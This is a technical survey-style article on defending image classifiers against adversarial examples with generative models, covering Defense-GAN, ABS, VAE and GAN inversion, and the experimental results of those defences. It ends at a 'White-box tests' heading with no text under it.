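# Defending image classifiers with generative models: reconstruction error in VAEs and GANs

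## Adversarial inputs and the generative models used against them

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label such as "7" or "cat". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described such inputs for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tested, they found a hard-to-see change that produced a wrong label. After more than a decade of work on the problem, networks are "still nowhere near as robust as human vision", according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

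Some defences use generative models, which are networks that produce images instead of labelling them. These defences reconstruct the input image and base the decision on the reconstruction, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) proposed replacing the input with the nearest image that a generative model can produce and passing that image to an ordinary classifier, which is called a projection defence. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) replaced the ordinary classifier with an analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS). ABS has one generative model for each class and picks the class whose model explains the input best, which makes it a generative classifier.

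### A changed digit, and how to measure the change

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Each image was a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). When they moved every pixel up or down by 0.25, choosing the direction from the sign of the classifier's weight at that pixel, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits altered by this much, and the added pattern does not look related to 3s or 7s.

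Given an image x, an attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ while the size of δ stays below some limit ε. The limit is a substitute for requiring that a human annotator still give both images the same label, which is harder to compute. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes the human requirement in its definition. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

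Everything then depends on what "size" means. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three distances in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. On a 28 by 28 image, which has 784 pixels, they come apart quickly:

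| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 pixels by 0.3 each | 25 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.1 each | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| All 784 pixels by 0.3 each | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

The single flipped pixel is the smallest change in the table by L0 and L2 and the largest by L-infinity. A defence can therefore perform well under one distance and badly under another, so a robustness figure means little unless the distance is specified.

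The direction of a change matters at least as much as its length. Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as a root mean square over the 784 pixels, which converts to L2 when multiplied by 28. Adversarial changes averaging about 1.6 in L2 brought the accuracy of a small network with two hidden layers to zero. Random noise five times as long, about 8.4, made the same network err on only 5% of images. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference using a linear classifier, which adds up weight times brightness over all the pixels. If the attacker nudges each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight, all the nudges push the sum the same way, whereas random nudges mostly cancel. The attacker's nudges move the sum by ε times the number of pixels times the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, that is 196 times the average size of a weight.

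Papers in this area often report two measures of robustness. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly when an attacker may change each by up to a fixed distance. The median adversarial distance is the size of change at which an attack reduces the model's accuracy to 50%. Researchers estimate both by running attacks, and a stronger attack might succeed where those fail, so both figures are upper bounds on the model's true robustness.

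### The images

Nearly all the experiments use one or more of four datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels, with most pixels close to black or white. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of training and test images, but of clothing. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) shrank these to 56 by 48 pixels and sorted them into male and female. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes, at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image.

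MNIST is an easy test for a defense. Its pixels are nearly binary, so rounding each one to black or white removes most changes smaller than 0.5, and there is no equivalent method for photographs.

### What the attacker knows, and the usual attacks

A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and every detail of the defence around it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the labels, but can still often fool the classifier by attacking a substitute. The attacker labels a small collection of images by querying the target, trains a substitute network on them, makes adversarial images against the substitute, and sends those images to the target. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between models, but the rate varies. In the MNIST tests of Szegedy and colleagues, between 2% and 87% of the images made against one model fooled another, depending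 on the pair.

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss J, the quantity that training tries to make small. The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step of size ε in that direction at every pixel:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

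where y is the correct label. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made a neural network err on 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Projected gradient descent takes many smaller gradient steps. After each step, it brings the image back within the permitted distance of the original. Attackers usually run it from several random starting points.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that works. It minimises

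$$\lVert\delta\rVert + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where f falls to zero once the network prefers the attacker's label, and a search over the constant c finds the smallest value that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner tried it on defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image.

That episode explains why researchers came to insist on adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. A defence can look strong merely because it makes gradients useless to the attacker, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This failure is called gradient masking.

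### Adversarial training, the standard rival

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with the fast gradient sign method and brought the 89.4% error rate down to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the idea as a single problem with two layers:

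$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who picks the worst change δ from the permitted set S. The outer minimisation is ordinary training of the weights θ against that worst case. Trained with projected gradient descent as the inner attacker, their networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they ran, well ahead of anything else in 2017. A year later, Schott and colleagues still called this method the only defence the field considered effective.

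Stutz and colleagues mention that adversarial training requires extra computation and loses some accuracy on clean images. The defender must also choose the set S of allowed perturbations in advance, and so guess what kind of change the attacker will make. Generative defences were appealing because they seemed to need no such guess. Samangouei and colleagues present theirs as a defence against any attack, because they train its generative model on clean images alone.

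### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN. (The "adversarial" in the name refers to a contest between two networks and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.) The generator G turns a short random vector z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and returns the probability that it came from the real data. The inventors compare the two to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on the same objective, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

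$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D classifies real images as real, and the second is high when it classifies generated images as generated. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, at the optimum the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, and D can do no better than output ½ for every image.

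Practice was rougher. When D gets too good, its output saturates and G receives almost no gradient to learn from. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with an unbounded score and the objective with

$$\min_G \max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}[D(G(z))]$$

Here the set 𝒟 contains only 1-Lipschitz functions, whose output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. For the best such D, usually called the critic, the difference between the two averages equals the earth-mover distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least work (mass times distance) needed to reshape one pile into the other. It varies smoothly as G improves.

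*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) introduced a reliable way to limit how sharply the critic's output changes with its input. It adds a penalty of 10 × (‖∇D‖ − 1)², which pulls the length of the critic's gradient towards 1 at points between real and generated images. Of 200 randomly chosen network designs, 147 reached a middling image-quality score only with this method, and none did so only with the original GAN objective. Defense-GAN uses this version of the Wasserstein GAN.

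A trained GAN lacks two things that matter for defence. It has no encoder to map an image back to its latent code, so the defender has to search for the code. It also doesn't provide the probability of a given image.

### Variational autoencoders

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which supplies both, at least approximately. Its decoder acts as the generator, mapping a code z to a distribution p(x|z) over images. Its encoder maps an image x to a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that might have produced it. The codes have a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian.

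Ideally one would train the model to maximise log p(x), the log-likelihood of the training images. That would mean adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which is infeasible. Kingma and Welling maximise a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the input. If the decoder is Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation s, then log p(x|z) is −‖G(z) − x‖² / 2s² plus a constant, where G(z) is the decoder's mean image. Maximizing this term therefore minimizes the squared L2 distance between the input and its reconstruction.

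The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL, penalizes the latent code. It is zero when the encoder's distribution matches the prior and grows as the two separate, so it discourages the encoder from using codes that are unlikely under the prior. For Gaussians it has a closed form. A coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which is 2 for a code centred at 2 with unit spread. Without this penalty the encoder could place its codes anywhere, and a code drawn from the prior would often decode to a meaningless image. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is also a KL divergence, that of the encoder's distribution from the correct distribution of codes given the image, so the bound is looser when the encoder approximates that distribution poorly.

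The ELBO is a score for a single image, so one can train one VAE on 3s and another on 7s, then classify a new image by which VAE gives it the higher score. ABS classifies in essentially this way. A GAN gives only the distance from the image to the nearest image it can generate.

### The off-manifold conjecture

All these defences rely on the assumption that natural images occupy a small, structured part of pixel space. *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) states that the vast majority of possible images look like random noise, and that the rare ones showing a recognisable object should fall along some coherent geometric structure. Such a structure is called a manifold and can be pictured as a thin curved surface. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class have only about 20 dimensions, in a pixel space of 3,072.

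The conjecture is that adversarial examples lie off this surface. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) offers the intuition that a perturbation which doesn't meaningfully change an image must push it away from the region where meaningful images lie. Stutz and colleagues point out an easy case in EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten digits than MNIST. Some background pixels have the same value in every image, so changing them immediately moves an image off the surface. The classifier was trained only on natural images, so its training did not prepare it for images elsewhere. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with over 90% confidence fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, so a short step away from a natural image can reach almost any label.

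If the conjecture is right, moving an input back to the surface should undo the attack. Samangouei and colleagues expect clean images to lie close to the range of their generator (the set of all images it can produce) and adversarial ones to lie farther away. For a projection defence to work, though, the range must pass close to every clean image that a user might submit, including unusual handwriting, or projection will distort clean inputs. The generated image nearest to a disturbed 3 must also be a 3, which is plausible if the disturbance points straight out from the surface but much less so if it runs partly along it.

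Schott and colleagues object that the classifier receiving the redrawn image is as vulnerable as before, and that many adversarial examples look like normal data to a person. Projecting an image onto the model's surface will not help if the image is an odd but genuine 5 that already lies there and the classifier labels it a 6. Stutz and colleagues call such an image an on-manifold adversarial example, provided that it really is more likely to be a 5. A generative classifier avoids the objection about a separate classifier, but its model of 5s must still fit the perturbed 5 better than its model of 6s does.

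These conditions are hard to check on photographs because the true surface is unknown. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) calls it "incredibly hard" to decide whether a natural image lies on or off the surface, and proposes using drawings of curves instead, since the experimenter controls how they are made. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tests the conjecture on points from a sphere, where the surface is known exactly. For real images, researchers have to use a learned approximation of the surface, usually the range of a trained generator.

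## Finding the nearest image a generator can produce

Defense-GAN and ABS both depend on the same search. The defender has a trained generator G and an input image x, and wants the latent code z whose image lies closest to x:

$$\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2$$

Researchers call this search inversion because it goes from an image back to a code. The remaining distance between the image and its closest generated match is the reconstruction error. Defense-GAN runs the search once. ABS runs it in each class's decoder, with a penalty on unlikely codes, and compares the results. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) also compares classes, but it uses a single generator that takes the class as an extra input, and returns the class whose generated image is closest to the original.

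### The algorithm

Trying every code is out of the question, since ten values for each of 20 coordinates already make 10²⁰ codes. Samangouei and colleagues use gradient descent instead:

1. Draw a random starting code z.
2. Generate G(z) and measure its squared distance from x.
3. Work out how that distance would change with each coordinate of z, and move z a small step in the direction that reduces it. The generator's weights stay fixed.
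4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until z has moved L times.
5. Do all of this from R different starting codes and keep the code with the smallest reconstruction error.

The gradient in step 3 is 2J(z)ᵀ(G(z) − x), where J(z) is the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each coordinate of the code. Each step therefore requires a forward and a backward pass through the generator. With L = 200 and R = 10, the usual settings for Defense-GAN on MNIST, one image requires 2,000 steps.

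Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) describe the same procedure in *The Robust Manifold Defense* and call it Invert and Classify. They note that the true minimum would be ideal, but that they have to use the result of gradient descent instead.

### Why the search gets stuck

Gradient descent is reliable on a convex function, one whose value midway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. Such a function has no false valleys. The reconstruction error of a neural network is generally not convex, and Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their generator turns two numbers into one:

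$$G(z_1, z_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + 2z_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3z_1 + z_2)\big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the target is 1. The code (−1, 1) gives exactly 1, and so does (1, 3). The code halfway between them, (0, 2), gives 2. The squared error is thus 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle, where convexity would require 0.

No algorithm is expected to find the nearest image quickly in the worst case. Lei and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a four-layer ReLU generator can produce a given output. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a generator. Each coordinate of the code represents a statement that is true or false, each hidden unit in one set outputs 1 if a particular condition of the puzzle fails, and the last layer adds up the failures. A code solves the puzzle if the total is 0. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting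 Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) extends this result to approximate inversion, which is what a defence needs. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, deciding whether any generated image lies within a given L2 distance of the target takes time exponential in the length of the code.

Those proofs use generators designed to make the search difficult. By contrast, *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (Hand and Voroninski, 2017) studies generators with random weights and suitable layer sizes. With high probability, the error surface of such a network slopes downhill everywhere except near two points, so gradient descent can get stuck only near those points.

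Trained generators fall in between. In *Surfing*, Song, Fan and Lafferty (2019) tested several on Fashion-MNIST, using targets the generator had produced, so a perfect answer always existed. From a single random start, gradient descent found the right code in over 99% of trials for VAE decoders. For the kind of Wasserstein GAN that Defense-GAN uses, it succeeded in 47%, 64% and 70% of trials with codes of length 5, 10 and 20. They raised the GAN rates to between 92% and 99% by saving copies of the generator during training. They solved the problem for the untrained copy first, where it is easy, then used each copy's solution as the starting point for the next.

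Results on other GANs varied. In *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Lipton and Tripathi recovered 98% of 1,000 codes almost exactly with plain gradient descent, and all of them when they randomly redrew any coordinate that left its permitted range. But they allowed 100,000 updates per image, 500 times as many as Defense-GAN's usual 200. With a small MNIST generator, Lei and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 updates, and gradient descent missed the global minimum in almost every case. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019) describes a larger GAN, trained on photographs of bedrooms, for which the search recovered none of the GAN's own images. For another, trained on faces, restarting the search fixed the failures.

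The generator may be unable to reproduce a real input exactly, so the defender cannot tell whether a large remaining error comes from the search or from the generator.

### Restarts, steps and running time

Samangouei and colleagues measured how L and R affect accuracy on MNIST under a black-box attack. The attack applied the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 to a substitute network. They trained the classifier on reconstructed images. The times are averages per image on one GeForce GTX Titan X graphics card.

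| Steps L | Restarts R | Total steps | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 70.4% | 53.3% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 86.2% | 67.2% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 95.2% | 82.0% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 98.1% | 89.6% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 99.7% | 94.6% | 0.41 |
| 25 | 10 | 250 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 0.09 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 95.7% | 85.2% | 0.17 |
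| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 0.68 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 98.7% | 93.3% | – |
| 800 | 10 | 8,000 | 99.3% | 93.2% | – |
| 1,600 | 10 | 16,000 | 99.6% | 90.8% | – |

With one start, the defence mislabels three in ten clean digits because the search often ends at an image of something else. Twenty starts nearly eliminate that error. For the same total number of steps, using more starts also works better than running each search longer. Dividing 2,000 steps among 20 starts gives 94.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 92.1% for 10 starts. Restarts add little time because they can run in parallel. At L = 200, going from 1 start to 20 lengthens the search only from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds, whereas doubling L doubles the time.

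Increasing L, the number of search steps, keeps improving accuracy on clean images up to 1,600 steps, but accuracy on attacked images peaks at 400 to 800 steps and then falls by about 2.5 percentage points, several times the reported spread. Samangouei and colleagues explain that the search fits the attacked image, x + δ, so after enough steps the reconstruction also begins to copy parts of δ. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy on attacked images peaked at 55% after 800 steps and was 53% after 1,600.

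So some of the protection on MNIST came from stopping the search early. The theoretical argument for projection is about the nearest image in the generator's range, but here a search that got closer to that image defended less well. The best L also depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack in advance.

### Training an encoder instead

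The defender can avoid the search by training an encoder, like that of a VAE, to predict the code from the image. Optimisation typically needs thousands of updates, while an encoder needs a single forward pass (*Personalized Image Generation with Deep Generative Models*, 2025). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Image Inversion* that optimisation reproduces images more faithfully, but that researchers have largely turned away from it in recent years because it is slow and diffusion models arrived. Hybrid methods use an encoder to estimate the code, then refine the estimate with gradient steps.

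Because the encoder is also a differentiable network, an attacker can follow the gradient from the classifier's output back through the generator and the encoder to the pixels, much as with an undefended classifier. Jalal and colleagues cite two earlier defences, MagNet and APE-GAN, that cleaned images with a single pass through a network and that Carlini and Wagner then broke.

Attackers can also aim at the encoder. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) took pairs of images and looked for a small change to the first that would make the VAE reconstruct the second. Their attack minimises the KL divergence between the codes of the two images, plus a constant times the size of the change. On a scale of resistance from 0 to 1, a plain VAE on MNIST scored 0.27, while DRAW, a VAE that builds its image in 16 steps and attends to one region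 at a time, scored 0.91. No attack reproduced the second image well without visibly distorting the first, so these autoencoders were harder to fool than classifiers usually are. Attacking a projection defence is easier, though, because any reconstruction that the classifier mislabels is enough.

### InvGAN

In *Invert and Defend*, Lin, Samangouei and colleagues (2019) built a hybrid called InvGAN to speed up Defense-GAN. They take an already trained generator G, draw codes z, and train an encoder I to recover each z from the generated image G(z). They don't train on real photographs because the generator cannot reproduce many of them, and forcing it to do so gives blurry results.

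The encoder's training combines three losses:

- The first is ‖z − I(G(z))‖, the distance between the original code and the recovered one.
- The second compares the images, with the formula max(‖G(z) − G(I(G(z)))‖, m). Once the pixel distance falls below the tolerance m, a closer match earns nothing, which stops the encoder from trading sharpness for a slightly smaller error.
- The third comes from a discriminator that tries to tell the original generated images from their reconstructions.

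Lin and colleagues give the image loss a weight of 100 and the other two losses a weight of 1. For an input x, the encoder supplies the starting code I(x). Gradient descent then refines this code by reducing the pixel distance ‖G(z) − x‖, as in Defense-GAN but from only one starting point.

On CIFAR-10 they checked whether a pretrained classifier could still recognise the reconstructions:

| Inversion method | Mean squared pixel error | Accuracy on reconstructions |
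|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent alone, 200 steps | 0.03 | 44% |
| InvGAN's encoder alone | 0.10 | 59% |
| InvGAN's encoder, then 200 steps | 0.08 | 59% |

Gradient descent alone gave the closest pixel match but lost the most content. The generated image with the smallest L2 distance to a photograph therefore often does not show the same object.

Lin and colleagues respond to this by measuring distance in feature space, but only to detect attacks, not in the search. They take Φ(x), the output of every layer of the classifier except the last, and flag an input as suspicious when ‖Φ(x) − Φ(G(z))‖ is large. An attack that barely changes the pixels can change these features a lot, because it must alter them to alter the label. They score detection by the probability that an attacked image is rated more suspicious than a clean one. Against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, this probability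 was 0.81 for InvGAN and 0.65 for Defense-GAN. The two systems also invert images differently, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of distance alone.

InvGAN with 1,000 refinement steps kept 66% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, compared with 44% for Defense-GAN and 95% for the classifier with no defence. That is a large loss of 29 points before any attack. Under BPDA, an attack that runs the real defence forwards and a simple differentiable stand-in backwards, InvGAN kept 87% accuracy on MNIST and 71% on Fashion-MNIST, against 79% and 59% for Defense-GAN. It did worse than Defense-GAN under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, with 78% against 83% on MNIST and 28% against 34% on Fashion-MNIST. That would be consistent with the earlier finding that a closer fit copies more of a large perturbation, but Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

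Attackers can also use the encoder. Lin and colleagues used G(I(x)) as a differentiable substitute for the search and computed the attack's gradients through it. The attack reduced InvGAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 88% on clean images to 49%.

They measure running time as restarts multiplied by steps, and by that measure InvGAN reaches a given clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST much sooner than Defense-GAN. But this measure doesn't account for the fact that restarts, unlike steps, can run in parallel. At the speed Samangouei and colleagues recorded, the 1,000 consecutive steps in InvGAN's defence tests would take about 2.7 seconds, four times as long as ten parallel starts of 200 steps.

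### A stable distance and an unstable image

Inversion produces two things, a distance and an image, and a small change to the input affects them very differently. Write d(x) for the distance from x to the generator's range:

$$d(x) = \min_z \lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2$$

This distance never changes by more than the input does. To prove it, take two inputs x and x′, and let G(z\*) be the generated image nearest to x. The nearest image to x′ is at least as close to x′ as G(z\*) is, and the triangle inequality then gives

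$$d(x') \;\le\; \lVert G(z^*) - x'\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert G(z^*) - x\rVert_2 + \lVert x - x'\rVert_2 \;=\; d(x) + \lVert x - x'\rVert_2$$

Swapping x and x′ gives the same inequality the other way round, so |d(x) − d(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂. The proof holds for any generator but assumes an exact minimum. Gradient descent can find a distance larger than d(x), and the result can vary with the random starts.

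No such guarantee holds for the nearest image. Suppose that images are single numbers and that the generator can produce only 0 and 2:

| Input | Nearest generated point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 0 and 2 tie | 1.00 |
| 1.01 | 2 | 0.99 |

When the input moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the distance rises by 0.01 and falls back, but the nearest point jumps from 0 to 2, a hundred times as far as the input moved. If 0 is a picture of a 3 and 2 is a picture of an 8, a projection defence then passes its classifier a perfect picture of an 8. A generative classifier would also change its answer at 1.00, but the distances to the two classes show how near an input is to that point. Schott and colleagues base their robustness bound for ABS on this.

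Jalal and colleagues use the triangle inequality to show that if two inputs are ε apart and each lies within η of the generator's range, their nearest images in that range are at most 2η + ε apart. In the example, η is 0.99 and ε is 0.02, so the limit is 2. The jump between nearest images can therefore be large only when the generator fits the inputs poorly. Limiting the attacker to a smaller ε does not help much in that case, because the 2η term remains.

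A real generator is continuous, so with one pixel, a generator that can produce 0 and 2 must also produce every number in between. The jump would disappear, but so would the defence, because the generator would reproduce 0.99 as 0.99. With two pixels, the range can avoid the straight path between the classes. For example, the range could be the half-circle that runs from (0, 0) up through (1, 1) and down to (2, 0). The nearest point to the input (0.99, 0) is then (0, 0), and the nearest point to (1.01, 0) is (2, 0), with the same distances and the same jump as before.

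The half-circle also contains points like (1, 1) that belong to neither class. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) prove a general version of this in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. They assume the classes form well-separated pieces and the latent codes come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. If there are fewer clusters than pieces, a continuous generator must also produce images that the real data would almost never contain. A standard GAN draws its codes from a single Gaussian, so the nearest image it can produce to a perturbed digit may not be a digit.

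## Defense-GAN: classifying the nearest generated image

Samangouei and colleagues designed Defense-GAN to process images before they reach an existing classifier. The defender first trains a Wasserstein GAN on the classifier's unperturbed training images, without labels. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the researchers used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation, with one generator covering all ten classes.

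To classify an image x, the defence inverts it, taking L gradient steps from each of R random starts, and gives the image made from the best code z\* to the classifier f:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(G(z^*)\big)$$

The classifier receives only the nearest generated image, not the input x. It labels that image in the same way whether the reconstruction error is large or small. Researchers now call this kind of preprocessing adversarial purification, and *NADD* (2026) lists autoregressive, energy-based and diffusion models alongside GANs as ways to do it.

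### Training the classifier on originals or on reconstructions

The defender can leave the classifier as it is, trained on the original images (Defense-GAN-Orig), or train it on their reconstructions G(z\*) (Defense-GAN-Rec). Defense-GAN-Orig needs no new classifier, while Defense-GAN-Rec requires an inversion for every training image. Samangouei and colleagues measured 0.68 seconds per inversion for L = 200 and R = 10, and at that rate 50,000 images take more than nine hours on one graphics card. Their code can also compute reconstructions during training, but they warn in its instructions that this is slow when L is large.

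They expected the two variants to perform equally well, because a good enough GAN would return each clean image almost unchanged. They compared the variants on a convolutional classifier with L = 200 and R = 10. The attack was the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, run on a substitute network.

| Test images | Trained on originals | Trained on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 97.1% | 98.6% |
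| MNIST, attacked | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 83.7% | 91.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, attacked | 45.9% | 51.2% |

On digits, the expectation roughly holds. On clothing, the classifier trained on originals does eight points worse on clean images than the one trained on reconstructions, so the reconstructions must differ from real photographs in ways that affect its predictions. With one start and 100 steps, the gap is much wider, 56% against 84%. Retraining adapts the classifier to the generator's errors but doesn't remove them.

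### The argument from an ideal GAN

Samangouei and colleagues motivate the method with two theoretical results. They first argue that the Wasserstein GAN's objective reaches its optimum only when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, apart from differences on a set of zero volume. The second result comes from an earlier paper on rebuilding images from a small number of measurements. Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that under ideal conditions

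$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\min_z \lVert G_t(z) - x \rVert_2\Big] \longrightarrow 0$$

where G_t is the generator after t steps of training. In words, the average distance from a clean image to the nearest generated image shrinks to zero.

The proof assumes that real and generated images both have a probability density over pixel space. If the generator's density is positive at an image, some latent code produces exactly that image, so its reconstruction error is zero. As training brings the generator's density closer to the data's, the share of real images that the generator cannot produce goes to zero. The error on those images is bounded because pixel values are bounded, so the average error also goes to zero.

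The theorem assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and that every update of the generator improves the objective. Kabkab and colleagues concede that this may be too strict in practice, since finding the best discriminator each time might be numerically infeasible. The theorem also relies on densities over pixel space. A generator that maps a short code to a much larger number of pixels produces a set of images with zero volume, like a sheet of paper in a room, so it has no such density. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the generators that Defense-GAN uses. It also concerns the exact minimum over z, which gradient descent may miss.

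Even for a generator that met every condition, the theorem would cover only clean images. Samangouei and colleagues hypothesise that projection should also reduce adversarial noise, because the noise follows a different distribution from the training images. The theorem cannot establish this, because it also holds for a generator that can produce every possible 28 by 28 image. Such a generator would reconstruct clean digits with zero error, but it would reproduce attacked digits just as accurately, so the defence would do nothing. The defender needs a generator that can produce the clean images but not the attacked ones. Training makes the GAN less likely to generate odd images, but the search looks for the closest image however unlikely its code is.

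Only a weak bound follows for an attacked image. If the clean image x lies exactly in the generator's range, then the nearest generated image to x + δ is at most ‖δ‖ away from x + δ, and so at most 2‖δ‖ away from x. A change of 0.3 at every pixel of an MNIST image has an L2 length of 8.4, which gives a limit of 16.8. That is 60% of the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one, which is 28. Whether projection works against changes of this size had to be tested experimentally.

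### Black-box tests

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifier architectures, labelled A to D. A and C have two convolutional layers each, B has three, and D has only fully connected layers. The black-box attacker had only 150 real images to start training a substitute. They paired each of the four targets with two substitute architectures, giving eight pairings. The attack was again the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3, applied to the remaining 9,850 test images. The defence used L = 200 and R = 10.

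The ranges below cover the eight pairings. MagNet is the earlier defence that cleans images with an autoencoder in a single pass.

| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21–81% | 21–51% |
| Defense-GAN, trained on reconstructions | 88–94% | 37–59% |
| Defense-GAN, trained on originals | 89–93% | 42–61% |
| MagNet | 46–76% | 30–55% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.3 | 11–98% | 26–78% |
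| Adversarial training, ε = 0.15 | 34–98% | 25–68% |

On MNIST, Defense-GAN's advantage over adversarial training is its consistency across classifiers. Adversarial training with the correct ε did better for classifiers A and C, with 97% to 98% accuracy, but worse for B and D. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training did better in six of the eight pairings, even when the defender had trained for an attack half as large as the real one. The two exceptions both involve classifier B, where adversarial training with ε = 0.3 did worse than no defence on both datasets. That looks more like a failed training run on one network than a limit of the method, though the experiments don't show which it was.

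Some of the low accuracy on clothing comes from the size of the attack. With L = 400, Defense-GAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 88% at ε = 0.1 to 75% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.3. On MNIST it fell only from 99% to 93% over the same range. Samangouei and colleagues note that people also have trouble recognising the clothes at ε = 0.3. An adversarial example is usually defined as one that fools the classifier but not a person, so the figures for smaller ε are more informative here.

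### White-box tests

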